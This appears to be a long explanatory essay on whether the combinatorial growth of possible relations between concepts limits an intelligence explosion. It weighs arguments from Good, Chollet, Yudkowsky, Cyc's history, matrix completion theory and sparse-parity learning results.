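# Would the difficulty of learning how concepts relate limit an intelligence explosion?

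## The argument and the premises it needs

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that the pace of improvement keeps rising. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity too. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which would soon leave human intelligence far behind and mean that people never needed to invent anything again.

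The loop in Good's story is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. The loop can run fast or slowly, and people use the word "explosion" for very different growth curves. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, works out a few. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. The first two curves are exponential, because the percentage growth rate stays the same, while Bostrom's is hyperbolic, with a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. Many people who reject the hyperbolic curve would accept a doubling every two years, so a sceptic has to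 say which curves the argument rules out.

### From relations to a limit on growth

One argument for doubting an intelligence explosion starts from the need to learn how concepts relate. A concept is a unit of thought, such as aspirin, blood or surgery. A relation is a fact or rule that links two or more concepts, such as "aspirin thins blood". Someone may know a lot about aspirin and a lot about surgery and still give a patient aspirin on the morning of an operation, because they haven't learned how the two relate. The order of a relation, written k, is the number of concepts that one must consider together to discover it. "Aspirin thins blood" has order two. A bad reaction that appears only when a patient takes three particular medicines at once has order three, and testing the medicines in pairs won't reveal it.

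From here the sceptic's argument runs through five premises.

1. What a mind can do depends on the relations it knows among its concepts.
2. The number of possible relations grows combinatorially, that is, with the number of ways to combine the concepts and not with the number of concepts.
3. The cost of learning grows with the number of possible relations.
4. Capability therefore grows ever more slowly as compute (computing power) grows.
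5. Self-improvement cannot outrun this slowdown.

Suppose a learner only has to learn how pairs of concepts relate. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900, about four times as many. If every pair takes the same amount of compute to learn, four times the compute is enough for about twice as many concepts, and sixteen times the compute is enough for about four times as many. Compute therefore has diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit adds fewer concepts than the one before.

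The usual mistake comes at the last step, where people infer that improvement is limited because its gains diminish. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives a case in which that conclusion is true. A system starts at level 1, and each generation adds half of what the previous one added, so the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The system can improve forever without exceeding 2. But Roman Yampolskiy, replying to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points to the harmonic series, in which the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These gains also shrink every time, but their sum eventually exceeds any level. After ten generations the two systems are at about 2.0 and 3.0. After a thousand, Walsh's system is still just under 2 and the harmonic one has reached about 7.5.

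Reaching 7.5 after a thousand generations is hardly an explosion either, unless the generations also get shorter. An explosion can still occur if there is a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes explosions that level off, perhaps well below the limits of intelligence itself, because the hardware or the type of algorithm allows no further improvement. So the fifth premise has to claim that the difficulty of further progress grows faster than improved AI's ability to overcome it, and that this happens early enough to matter.

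### Where the argument comes from

No published text appears to state all five premises together. The argument combines related arguments, most of which apply combinatorics to something other than learning. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts critiques of the intelligence explosion into doubts about growth assumptions, proposed bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement and complaints about rhetoric. It has no separate category for the difficulty of learning how concepts relate.

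The oldest related argument is in the report on the state of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of possible groupings of its items grows far faster, and a program that has to search through them soon runs out of time. This is nearly the same as the second premise. But Lighthill was criticizing the search methods of his day, and a program that learns which groupings matter does not have to search them all.

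Later attempts at self-improving programs gave the worry some support. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recounts how AM and Eurisko, the two programs by Douglas Lenat that came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, worked well for a while and then stalled. Genetic programming, which evolves code by trial and selection, stalled too. These failures led to a dictum called the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that the idea of a machine improving itself without bound is a mistake. Hall agrees that these programs stalled but rejects the dictum. He argues that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same logic it should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it did not, he concludes that there must be some way to shrink the search as complexity grows, though he does not know what it is.

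Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made another related argument in 2011, the "complexity brake". In the passage that Walsh quotes, they argue that a deeper understanding of natural systems requires ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories, which slows progress towards understanding cognition. They do not mention counting combinations. Thorstad makes a similar point by comparing research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Thorstad also cites figures for two fields. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

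The semiconductor figure is awkward for the sceptic, however, because chips kept improving exponentially over those same years as the industry kept adding labour and capital. Thorstad considers that growth in inputs unsustainable, and for human researchers he may well be right. The fifth premise has to settle whether it is also unsustainable when the product of the research can itself do research.

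Two texts use the combinatorial explosion to argue against a runaway AI, and both apply it to prediction. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, lists five limits on AI: compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world. The combinatorial explosion appears only under predictability. The writer argues that even an AI a thousand times smarter than people could not foresee how a complex system will unfold, just as weather forecasts lose their value within days. This limit would apply even to a mind that had already learned every relation there is. The post's remark that AI models need exponentially more data for linear gains is closer to the fourth premise. One commenter replied that such regularities describe particular algorithms, and that humans, who learn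 from far less data than language models do, show that better algorithms are possible.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, makes the most similar argument and includes data. It starts from the idea that intelligence serves to predict and plan, and argues that exponential gains in computing bring only linear gains in that ability. In one experiment, the chess program Stockfish chose the next move in each of 100 half-played games, under various limits on how many positions it could search. Its choices were compared with the three best moves from a search of 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. Stockfish chose one of those three moves as often after searching 2^23 positions as after searching 2^30, which is 128 times as many. Past roughly 2^19 positions, each doubling changed its choice in only about 5 percent of cases.

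These are clearly diminishing returns. But they are measured by the same program's own evaluation, and the paper also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time will win 60 to 70 percent of games, which is a large return on a small difference. The paper also acknowledges that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish soundly. A good learned sense of a position did more than a deeper search. This counts against the combinatorial argument, which needs the learning to take a lot of resources as well.

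A related argument draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the amount of computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Walsh observes that even exponential improvement is not enough for some problems, but concedes that shortcuts often work in practice when exact solutions are infeasible. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this reasoning ignores extra resources, constant factors and the disproportionate benefits of small advantages in intelligence. Ramez Naam has built such diminishing returns into models of growth, as has Edward Felten in a post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy.

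### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He treats intelligence as a property of a whole situation, which includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and its tools. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and a gifted child who grew up in the jungle would not become a scientist. On this view, most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, machines and institutions, so a person's surroundings would soon limit what a better brain could do. Chollet points out that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. He argues that civilisation as a whole builds AI, and that future AI systems would contribute to that effort.

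Chollet points to self-improving loops that already exist, such as better robots helping to build better robots and investors reinvesting their gains. His main example is science, which produces tools, such as computers and the internet, that speed up further science. If such loops led to explosive growth, he argues, science should have exploded by now. But in his judgement, physics achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, mathematics advances at about the same pace as in 1920, and medicine has improved linearly for decades. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that the resources science consumes grow exponentially while its output stays roughly linear, though he grants that the example of science is not a mathematical proof.

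Chollet argues that output is limited because when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. The pioneers of a field make the easy discoveries, so their successors have to learn more before they can contribute, and they end up in narrower specialities. Researchers also have to keep up with one another, which gets harder as their numbers grow. This is the closest Chollet comes to the combinatorial argument, because the number of possible links between researchers grows in the same way as the number of possible pairs of concepts, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader said its only valid argument was the one about bottlenecks and the difficulty of collaboration, and added that the economist Robin Hanson had made it years earlier.

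Still, a link between two people differs from a relation between two concepts, and even for people, the number of possible links overstates how much communication is needed. A laboratory of a hundred people contains 4,950 possible pairs, but most of them never need to speak because the laboratory has teams, seminars and textbooks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts the self-improvement loop, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He largely agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blames human bureaucracies for this and would not expect a single unified agent to obstruct itself in the same way. He rejects the general rule that self-improving systems progress linearly, citing the exponential growth of world GDP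 as a counterexample.

GDP growth is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky wants, because an economy can grow exponentially while each unit of research yields less and less, as long as the inputs grow fast enough. That is roughly Chollet's picture of science. The two sides also don't agree on a unit of progress. Hall sees an exponential trend in the same history of science and technology. Walsh notes that any exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so "linear progress" means little without a stated scale.

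Yudkowsky is more persuasive on communication. He argues that if smarter parts always had more trouble coordinating, humans would not be so much smarter than chimpanzees. He also recalls the chess game in which Garry Kasparov, alone, beat thousands of opponents who conferred on an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that speech connects human brains poorly, a handicap that machines need not share. One chess game is thin evidence, but he also points out that every new human has to start learning from scratch, whereas what one program has learned can be copied to another. This bears directly on the combinatorial argument, because a thousand copies of an AI would not each have to learn the relations between concepts, however many there are.

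Yudkowsky's reply to another of Chollet's arguments matters even more for the third premise. Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this exasperating, since the theorem concerns random problems. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a coin. Two hundred tosses can come out in 2^200 ways, a number with 61 digits. A learner that considers every sequence equally likely will never learn anything, even from a thousand heads in a row. If a learner instead assumes only that the coin has some fixed bias, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss, after M heads and N tails, at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A couple of hundred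 tosses bring this learner close to the true bias, despite the huge number of possible sequences.

So the difficulty of learning depends on how much structure the world has and how well the learner's assumptions match it, rather than on the number of possibilities alone. Assumptions also limit what can be learned. Laplace's rule, for example, can never detect that a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. Hall reports the sceptical version of this point, that the stronger a learner's built-in assumptions, the faster it learns and the less it can learn. A defender of the third premise could say that no simple assumption captures the relations that matter for AI research, but that is an empirical claim and would need evidence.

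Yudkowsky relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days, without any human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. The 2023 forum post fairly objects that a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and play it millions of times, which nobody can do with the world. Yudkowsky also guesses at the effect of bottlenecks rather than measuring it, suggesting that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Nobody disputes that learning takes some experience, but his best general point is that this doesn't mean it takes a lot, let alone enough to stop the loop. Chollet's essay never shows that it takes that much.

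### What would confirm or refute each premise

The premise that capability depends on knowing how concepts relate would gain support if AI systems that know two facts separately failed at tasks that require combining them. It would lose support if systems got much better at hard tasks without learning more about how concepts relate, for instance by looking facts up or reasoning for longer.

Arithmetic gives the number of possible relations between concepts, but we need observation to learn how many of them matter. Most pairs of concepts, such as aspirin and Tuesday, have no relation worth learning, and many of the rest follow from a general rule. The number of possible relations would begin to limit an intelligence explosion if important relations often involved four or five concepts at once and followed no rule.

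Compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately, is the key evidence on how much training a system needs to learn how concepts relate. A system with this ability does not need training on each combination. If the training needed instead grows in proportion to the number of combinations, even when they all follow a shared rule, the sceptic is right about the third premise, on which most of the argument depends.

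Slowing returns to compute should show up in scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its parameters, data or compute grow. Slowing returns alone would not prove the argument right, because they can have many causes. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, claims that something like IQ rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. By that estimate, the range from very low to very high human IQ corresponds to nearly a hundredfold difference in training compute. Even if the claim is correct, it does not show that the difficulty of learning relations causes the slowdown. To show that, the curve would have to bend in the particular way expected if the compute needed to learn relations grows combinatorially.

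The remaining question is whether AI researchers would improve faster than learning gets harder. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find, and it would not happen if extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. This can be tested by measuring the return to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The evidence would favour the sceptic if r stayed well below one as AI took over more of the research. But if r stayed above one and compute did not limit experiments, AI would be improving itself faster than learning got harder, however difficult learning turned out to be.

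## Counting the relations that have to be learned

The second premise, that possible relations grow combinatorially, is the easiest to check because it is arithmetic. Each of n concepts can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Similarly, n(n − 1)(n − 2) counts every group of three six times, once for each order, so there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 such groups. The number of groups of k concepts, called "n choose k", is n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. There are 2^n groups of all sizes, since each concept is either in a group or out of it.

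| Concepts | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion | a number with 302 digits |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 1.7 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^18 | a number with 30,103 digits |

Discussions of a combinatorial explosion often move from the middle columns to the last one, which grows much faster. Doubling the number of concepts multiplies the pairs by about four, the triples by about eight, and the groups of k by about 2^k. That is steep, but for any fixed k it is far slower than the growth of 2^n, which doubles with each added concept. The last column applies only if a group of any size, even 50,000 concepts, might have a fact of its own that can't be learned from any smaller group. Direction and type matter much less. "Aspirin thins blood" is different from "blood thins aspirin", so counting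 both directions doubles the number of pairs, and allowing fifty types of link multiplies it by fifty, but doubling the number of concepts still multiplies the total by about four.

These numbers are easier to judge against the size of a language model and its training set. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For 100,000 concepts, that is 3,400 tokens and 80 parameters for every pair. But there are about ten triples for every token and over 400 for every parameter. SGLang's documentation page *Ling-2.5-1T* gives a figure of 29 trillion tokens for another recent model, which still leaves nearly six triples per token. So a current model has room for a separate entry for every pair of 100,000 concepts, and the sceptic's count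 becomes daunting only for triples.

The comparison is rough because tokens and relations don't correspond one to one. A paragraph that mentions twenty concepts contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of them. But most text repeats the same popular concepts, and many rare pairs never appear.

### How many of the possible relations hold

Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2005), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, measured what fraction of the possible links exist in three networks of English words. The first network came from an experiment in which more than 6,000 people read words such as "cat" and wrote down the first word that came to mind. Steyvers and Tenenbaum linked two words if at least two people had given one in response to the other. The network had 5,018 words, and the average word was linked to 22 others, or 0.44 percent of the rest. That comes to about 55,000 links out of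 12.6 million possible pairs.

The other two networks are sparser. The 1911 edition of Roget's thesaurus sorts 29,381 words into 1,000 categories, and the average word belongs to 1.7 of them. WordNet, a database of words and their meanings, has 122,005 words and 99,642 meanings. Words have 1.6 links on average and meanings have 4.0. That makes about 300,000 links out of nearly 25 billion possible ones, or roughly one in 80,000.

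All of these counts underestimate what people know. Someone who answers "dog" to "cat" also knows that cats purr, but the experiment recorded only the first answer. Even if each concept had 2,200 relations, a hundred times as many as in the first network, a mind with 100,000 concepts would have 110 million relations to learn, or about 2 percent of the 5 billion pairs.

This estimate assumes that the number of relations per concept stays the same as concepts accumulate. Steyvers and Tenenbaum's model of how such networks grow offers some support for that. The model links each new word to some of the words already connected to an existing word, much as "poodle" would be linked to some of the words connected to "dog". In networks grown this way, the average distance between two words was 3.00 links, compared with 3.04 in the real association network. The 100,001st concept adds 100,000 possible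 pairs, but the model links it only within one neighbourhood. A good match on a few averages doesn't prove that minds grow like this, and Steyvers and Tenenbaum don't claim to describe the psychological mechanism in detail.

Anyone who learns from text can benefit from sparsity without checking every pair of concepts to find the few that are related. People write about aspirin and blood together and hardly ever about aspirin and Tuesday, so the learner starts with pairs that somebody else thought worth mentioning. Sparsity would not help a learner that picked pairs at random, because it would have to check them all.

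### Categories and inheritance

A learner doesn't need to learn each true relation separately. In 1969 the psychologists Collins and Quillian proposed that people store concepts in a tree of categories, with each trait attached to the most general category it applies to. On this account, a person can work out that robins have wings from knowing that robins are birds and that birds have wings. If a thousand kinds of bird share fifty traits, a learner who uses the category has to learn 1,050 facts instead of 50,000. A thousand of these facts identify each kind as a bird, and the other fifty are the traits that birds share.

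Roget's thesaurus provides actual figures for the same calculation. Its 1,000 categories contain about fifty words each, so listing every pair of words that share a category would take about 1.2 million entries. The thesaurus conveys the same information with about 50,000 entries, each placing a word in a category.

A rule can also cover unrelated pairs, which are by far the most numerous. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives an example from Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. For about a thousand occupations, Cyc's builders wrote about a thousand rules such as "Surgeons are doctors", plus one general assertion that any two occupations are probably separate unless one is a kind of the other. This saved them from writing a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons".

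However, Steyvers and Tenenbaum point out that inheritance clearly suits only concepts that fall into a taxonomy, such as animals, and that even there it works properly only for typical members. Penguins, for example, would inherit flight as well as wings from the category of birds unless somebody added an exception. Many relations, such as which foods go together, don't form a tree.

### A short list of numbers for each concept

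Relations that don't fit into a tree may still have a simpler structure. They can be written as a table with one row and one column for each concept, where each cell holds a number that describes how the row's concept relates to the column's. If the table has low rank, a short list of numbers for each row and each column is enough to calculate every cell, by multiplying the matching numbers in the cell's row and column lists and adding the products.

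Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, use film ratings as an example. Suppose two numbers describe how much a viewer likes comedy and horror, and two more describe how much of each a film contains. A viewer with 4 for comedy and 1 for horror should then rate a film with 1 for comedy and 0.5 for horror at 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. If a few factors like these account for most people's taste, a company can predict millions of ratings that nobody has given.

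If each of 100,000 concepts has a list of 100 numbers, there are 10 million numbers in place of 5 billion pairs, or one for every 500. One list per concept is enough if every relation is the same in both directions. Otherwise, each concept needs two lists, one for its row in the table of relations and one for its column. Candès and Recht give the number of independent quantities in such a table as (2n − r)r, where n is the number of concepts and r is the rank, here 100. This comes to 19.99 million for a table of 10 billion cells, again about one for every 500. Each additional concept adds 100 or 200 numbers, however many concepts there already are. A language model can also represent more features than its lists have entries by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

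A learner has to work out these lists from the cells it has seen. Mathematicians call this problem matrix completion. Candès and Recht proved that a standard optimisation method can solve it for most low-rank tables. The method picks the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that agree with the known cells. The nuclear norm tends to be small when a table consists of a few strong patterns. With high probability, this method recovers every missing cell exactly if the number of known cells is at least C n^(5/4) r log n, where C is an unspecified constant. When r is no more than n^(1/5), the exponent falls from 5/4 to 6/5.

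The better exponent, which the paper's abstract gives first, applies only to ranks up to 10 when there are 100,000 concepts. At rank 100 the exponent is 5/4, and setting C to 1 gives about 2 billion known cells, a fifth of the table. That is a real reduction, but much smaller than the one from 5 billion pairs to 10 million numbers.

*The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) showed that, for a typical table, any method needs on the order of nr log n cells chosen at random. In the example, with the constant again set to 1, this is about 115 million cells, or a little over 1 percent of the table. The logarithm appears because random sampling takes a long time to reach the last few rows, and nobody can work out how a concept relates to others without seeing any of its relations.

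Candès and Tao also proved that the same optimisation method succeeds with a number of cells proportional to nr(log n)^6, which is close to this limit in how fast it grows. For 100,000 concepts, (log n)^6 is about 2.3 million, so with the other constants set to 1 the theorem requires 23 trillion cells, over 2,000 times as many as the table contains. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at this size, but it does establish that for a fixed rank the number of relations a learner has to see grows only a little faster than the number of concepts. The second and third premises are about this kind of growth.

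The theorems hold only under certain conditions, and learning about the world may violate any of them. The rank has to stay low as concepts are added. If it doubled whenever the number of concepts doubled, the amount to learn would quadruple, as the number of pairs does. The patterns also have to be spread across the table. Candès and Recht give the example of a table that is zero everywhere except in one corner cell. It has rank one, the lowest possible for a table that isn't all zeros, yet someone who sees a random 90 percent of its cells has a 10 percent chance of seeing only zeros. Finally, the known cells have to be a random sample, which text certainly isn't.

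Steyvers and Tenenbaum give another reason not to assume that the relations among concepts have a rank of 100 just because that assumption gives a convenient result. In human associations, a few words, such as "food" and "money", have many links and most words have few. They report that Latent Semantic Analysis, which describes each word by a list of numbers and treats nearby words as related, does not reproduce this pattern. This is evidence against calculating relations from nearness alone. It is weaker evidence against using lists of numbers in general, because another rule could include a number for how readily each word forms links.

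### What happened to Cyc

Cyc is the closest thing to a direct test of how much work it takes for people to supply relations one by one. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, after his programs AM and Eurisko had stalled. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) explained that they had stalled because they had too little knowledge. He argued that most learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so a learner that knows more also learns faster. He planned to enter by hand the tens of millions of facts and rules that everybody knows, after which the program could learn the rest by reading.

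This is nearly the reverse of the sceptic's third premise, because on Lenat's theory each relation learned makes the next one easier to learn. He had some evidence for this, reporting that as Cyc grew, its builders could increasingly reuse concepts they had already defined, and each new fact took less work to enter. By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. Around then, he thought, it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, and he jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994.

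In 1995 Lenat estimated that Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions, which had taken a hundred person-years to enter by hand. That is ten assertions per concept, or one for every 5,000 pairs of concepts, although many were general rules that covered far more than one pair. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, each assertion took about twelve minutes. At that rate, entering an assertion for each of the 5 billion pairs would take half a million person-years. Lenat still expected Cyc to start learning for itself, and wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

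Cyc never became able to take over its own learning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company behind Cyc was selling it to businesses, and that for each new job its staff still interviewed experts and read documents to supply the knowledge. According to an obituary of Lenat on Dignity Memorial, he estimated in 1986 that the project would need 350 person-years to come anywhere near success. He and his collaborators put more than 2,000 person-years into it and wrote over 25 million rules.

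The figures don't show effort growing with the number of combinations, so they don't prove, as a sceptic might claim, that there are too many relations to learn. Two thousand person-years for 25 million rules works out at about ten minutes per rule, compared with twelve in 1995. The two totals may not count the same things, so the small drop means little. But if the time needed to add a rule had risen with the number of concepts already there, a large increase should be visible. The figures also don't support Lenat's prediction that a system with tens of millions of entries would learn faster and faster, since people were still writing rules by hand after Cyc reached 25 million.

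The bigger problem with using Cyc as evidence is that it measures the effort of entering knowledge by hand, which turned out to be a poor guide to the effort of learning it. In 1995 Lenat thought that statistics could not determine who "they" are in a sentence such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and that machine learning would probably never scale up without something like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that neural networks have since contributed to major progress on many of the tasks Cyc was meant for, including translation and language understanding, and that language models contain enormous amounts of knowledge that nobody entered as rules. They also think that gaps remain, want a new, openly available store of checked knowledge, and consider it unsettled how far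 one can get without something like Cyc. Even so, most of the knowledge in language models came from text, without anyone spending ten minutes on each rule.

### Where the number of combinations still matters

Some relations involve more than two concepts. Cyc's builders found their first notation awkward for facts such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so they moved to a more expressive logic. Chaudhri and colleagues see the same weakness in ConceptNet, a database that records each relation as a link between two concepts. They point out that a drug may raise or lower a gene's activity depending on the context, which a single link between the drug and the gene cannot express.

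A high order doesn't by itself make relations hard to learn, however. A thousand cities form 166 million triples, and in each triple any of the three cities might lie between the other two. But two coordinates per city, or 2,000 numbers, are enough to determine whether one does, and which, for every triple. The drug and the gene are a harder case if the effect is different in every context and no underlying mechanism predicts it. Finding such a relation can also take far more work than storing it.

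Exceptions are a less obvious problem because there may be few of them at first. Lenat treated nearly all of Cyc's assertions as true only by default. For example, people can usually see each other's noses and not their hearts, but a surgeon can see a patient's heart during heart surgery. Suppose each concept has a list of 100 numbers, and these lists correctly predict the relations among 100,000 concepts except for one pair in a thousand. That leaves 5 million exceptions to learn alongside 10 million numbers. With 200,000 concepts, there would be 20 million of each. With a million concepts, there would be 500 million exceptions and only 100 million numbers. This assumes the share of exceptions stays the same. If each concept instead had a fixed number of exceptions, the total number of exceptions would grow no faster than the lists.

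Some facts follow from no pattern. Many of these don't weaken the case for an explosion, because each is about a single concept. The year a town was founded may be impossible to guess, but a thousand towns have only a thousand founding years. The sceptic's case depends on patternless facts about combinations of concepts. If each of the 5 billion pairs had a yes-or-no answer as random as a coin toss, a learner would have to look at every pair, although the answers would fit into 625 megabytes. The answers for all the triples would fill about 21 terabytes, and those for all groups of four about 520,000 terabytes.

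Design choices in AI research could have relations like this. Suppose a laboratory has twenty choices to make about a model, each with two options, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible designs. If every combination behaved in its own unpredictable way, the laboratory would have to test them all to find the best. If the choices only affect one another in pairs, and the effects add together, then 211 numbers determine the result of every design: one for a baseline, twenty for the individual choices and 190 for the pairs.

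## When the cost of learning a relation grows combinatorially

The laboratory with twenty design choices could easily learn how they affected the result because the effects of single choices and pairs added up to the whole. Suppose instead that a training run succeeds when an odd number of three choices are switched on and fails otherwise, and nobody knows which three. In the records of past runs with random settings, each of the three is on in half of the successes and half of the failures, just like the seventeen that make no difference. Pairs look irrelevant too. Only someone who considers the right three together will see a pattern, and twenty choices form 1,140 groups of three.

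Computer scientists call this kind of rule a sparse parity. There are n inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if the sum of k secret inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five inputs, of which the first, second and fourth are secret. If the inputs are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the secret ones add up to 2, so the label is 0. Someone who knows that the first and second inputs matter but hasn't found the fourth can't predict the label better than a coin toss, because the fourth is as likely to flip the answer as not.

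Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a guess with all but one of the secret inputs right predicts the label no better than a guess with all of them wrong, like a combination lock that doesn't click until every digit is correct. Here k is the order of the relation. The sceptic's third premise, that the difficulty of learning grows with the number of possible combinations, is true for many learners.

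### The size of the search

A thousand inputs form 1.4 × 10^15 groups of six, about eight million times as many as there are groups of three. Identifying the right group takes very little data. A wrong group of six predicts the label of a random example correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong groups. After sixty examples, there is about one chance in a thousand that any wrong group still fits. But a computer that checked a billion groups per second could take sixteen days to find the right one, and nearly three years if there were 2,000 inputs.

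Neural networks don't check groups one by one, but a theorem limits how much better they can do. It applies to learners that use statistical queries, for which *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the standard definition. The learner chooses a quantity that it could calculate for any example and receives that quantity's average over all examples, to within some tolerance. It never receives an individual example. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works much like this, because each adjustment to the network is based on an average over a batch of examples.

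Averages reveal little about a parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a query with tolerance τ can test for only about 1/τ² possible secret groups of inputs. For all the others, the answer is the same as if the labels were random. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query tests about 10,000 groups, so finding a secret pair among 1,000 inputs would take around 50 queries, a group of three about 17,000, and a group of six about 140 billion. For a fixed tolerance, the number of queries needed to find a group of k among n inputs grows as n^k.

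Barak and colleagues tested whether real networks come near this limit. They trained fifteen kinds of small network on parities of two, three or four inputs out of ten, twenty or thirty. At the best learning rate, each kind solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, and the number of steps grew roughly as the theory predicts. The error usually stayed at the level of guessing for a long time, then fell suddenly.

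None of the networks succeeded unusually early in a million trials, so they weren't guessing at random. In the simplest case that Barak and colleagues analyse, the first adjustment to a secret input differs very slightly from the adjustment to an irrelevant one, and training amplifies the difference. Detecting this difference takes about n^(k−1) examples when k of the n inputs are secret. For six secret inputs among 1,000, that is 10^15 examples, ignoring constant factors.

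On a parity of three inputs out of forty, widening the network sped up learning only up to a point. A better training method that still relies on averages won't remove the exponent. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) describes a variant of gradient descent that reaches the theoretical minimum for such methods. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses the same count of groups to derive a minimum for how much a network's neurons must differ from one another, though more precision or training time can partly make up for less difference.

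### Learners that avoid the search

These limits apply to learners that see only averages. A learner that compares individual examples can easily find a noise-free parity. If two examples differ in just one input and have different labels, that input must be secret. Random examples differ in hundreds of inputs, but the learner can combine them into new ones. If it adds two examples, labels included, and writes 1 wherever the sum is odd and 0 wherever it is even, the result is another valid example. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, combines examples this way until each contains a single input.

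In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) estimate that with n inputs, this method needs about n examples and n³ steps, however many of the inputs the relation involves. For 1,000 inputs, that is about a billion steps, and the number of possible groups of six inputs is over a million times larger.

But this method fails when some labels are wrong. If 10 percent of them are, the label of a sum of twenty examples is right only 50.6 percent of the time, and elimination may add up hundreds of examples. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that when labels are noisy, every known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) notes that one algorithm does somewhat better than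 statistical queries when the secret group can be of any size, but it is not known whether a fast algorithm exists. Cryptographers have built several encryption schemes on the assumption that no fast algorithm exists.

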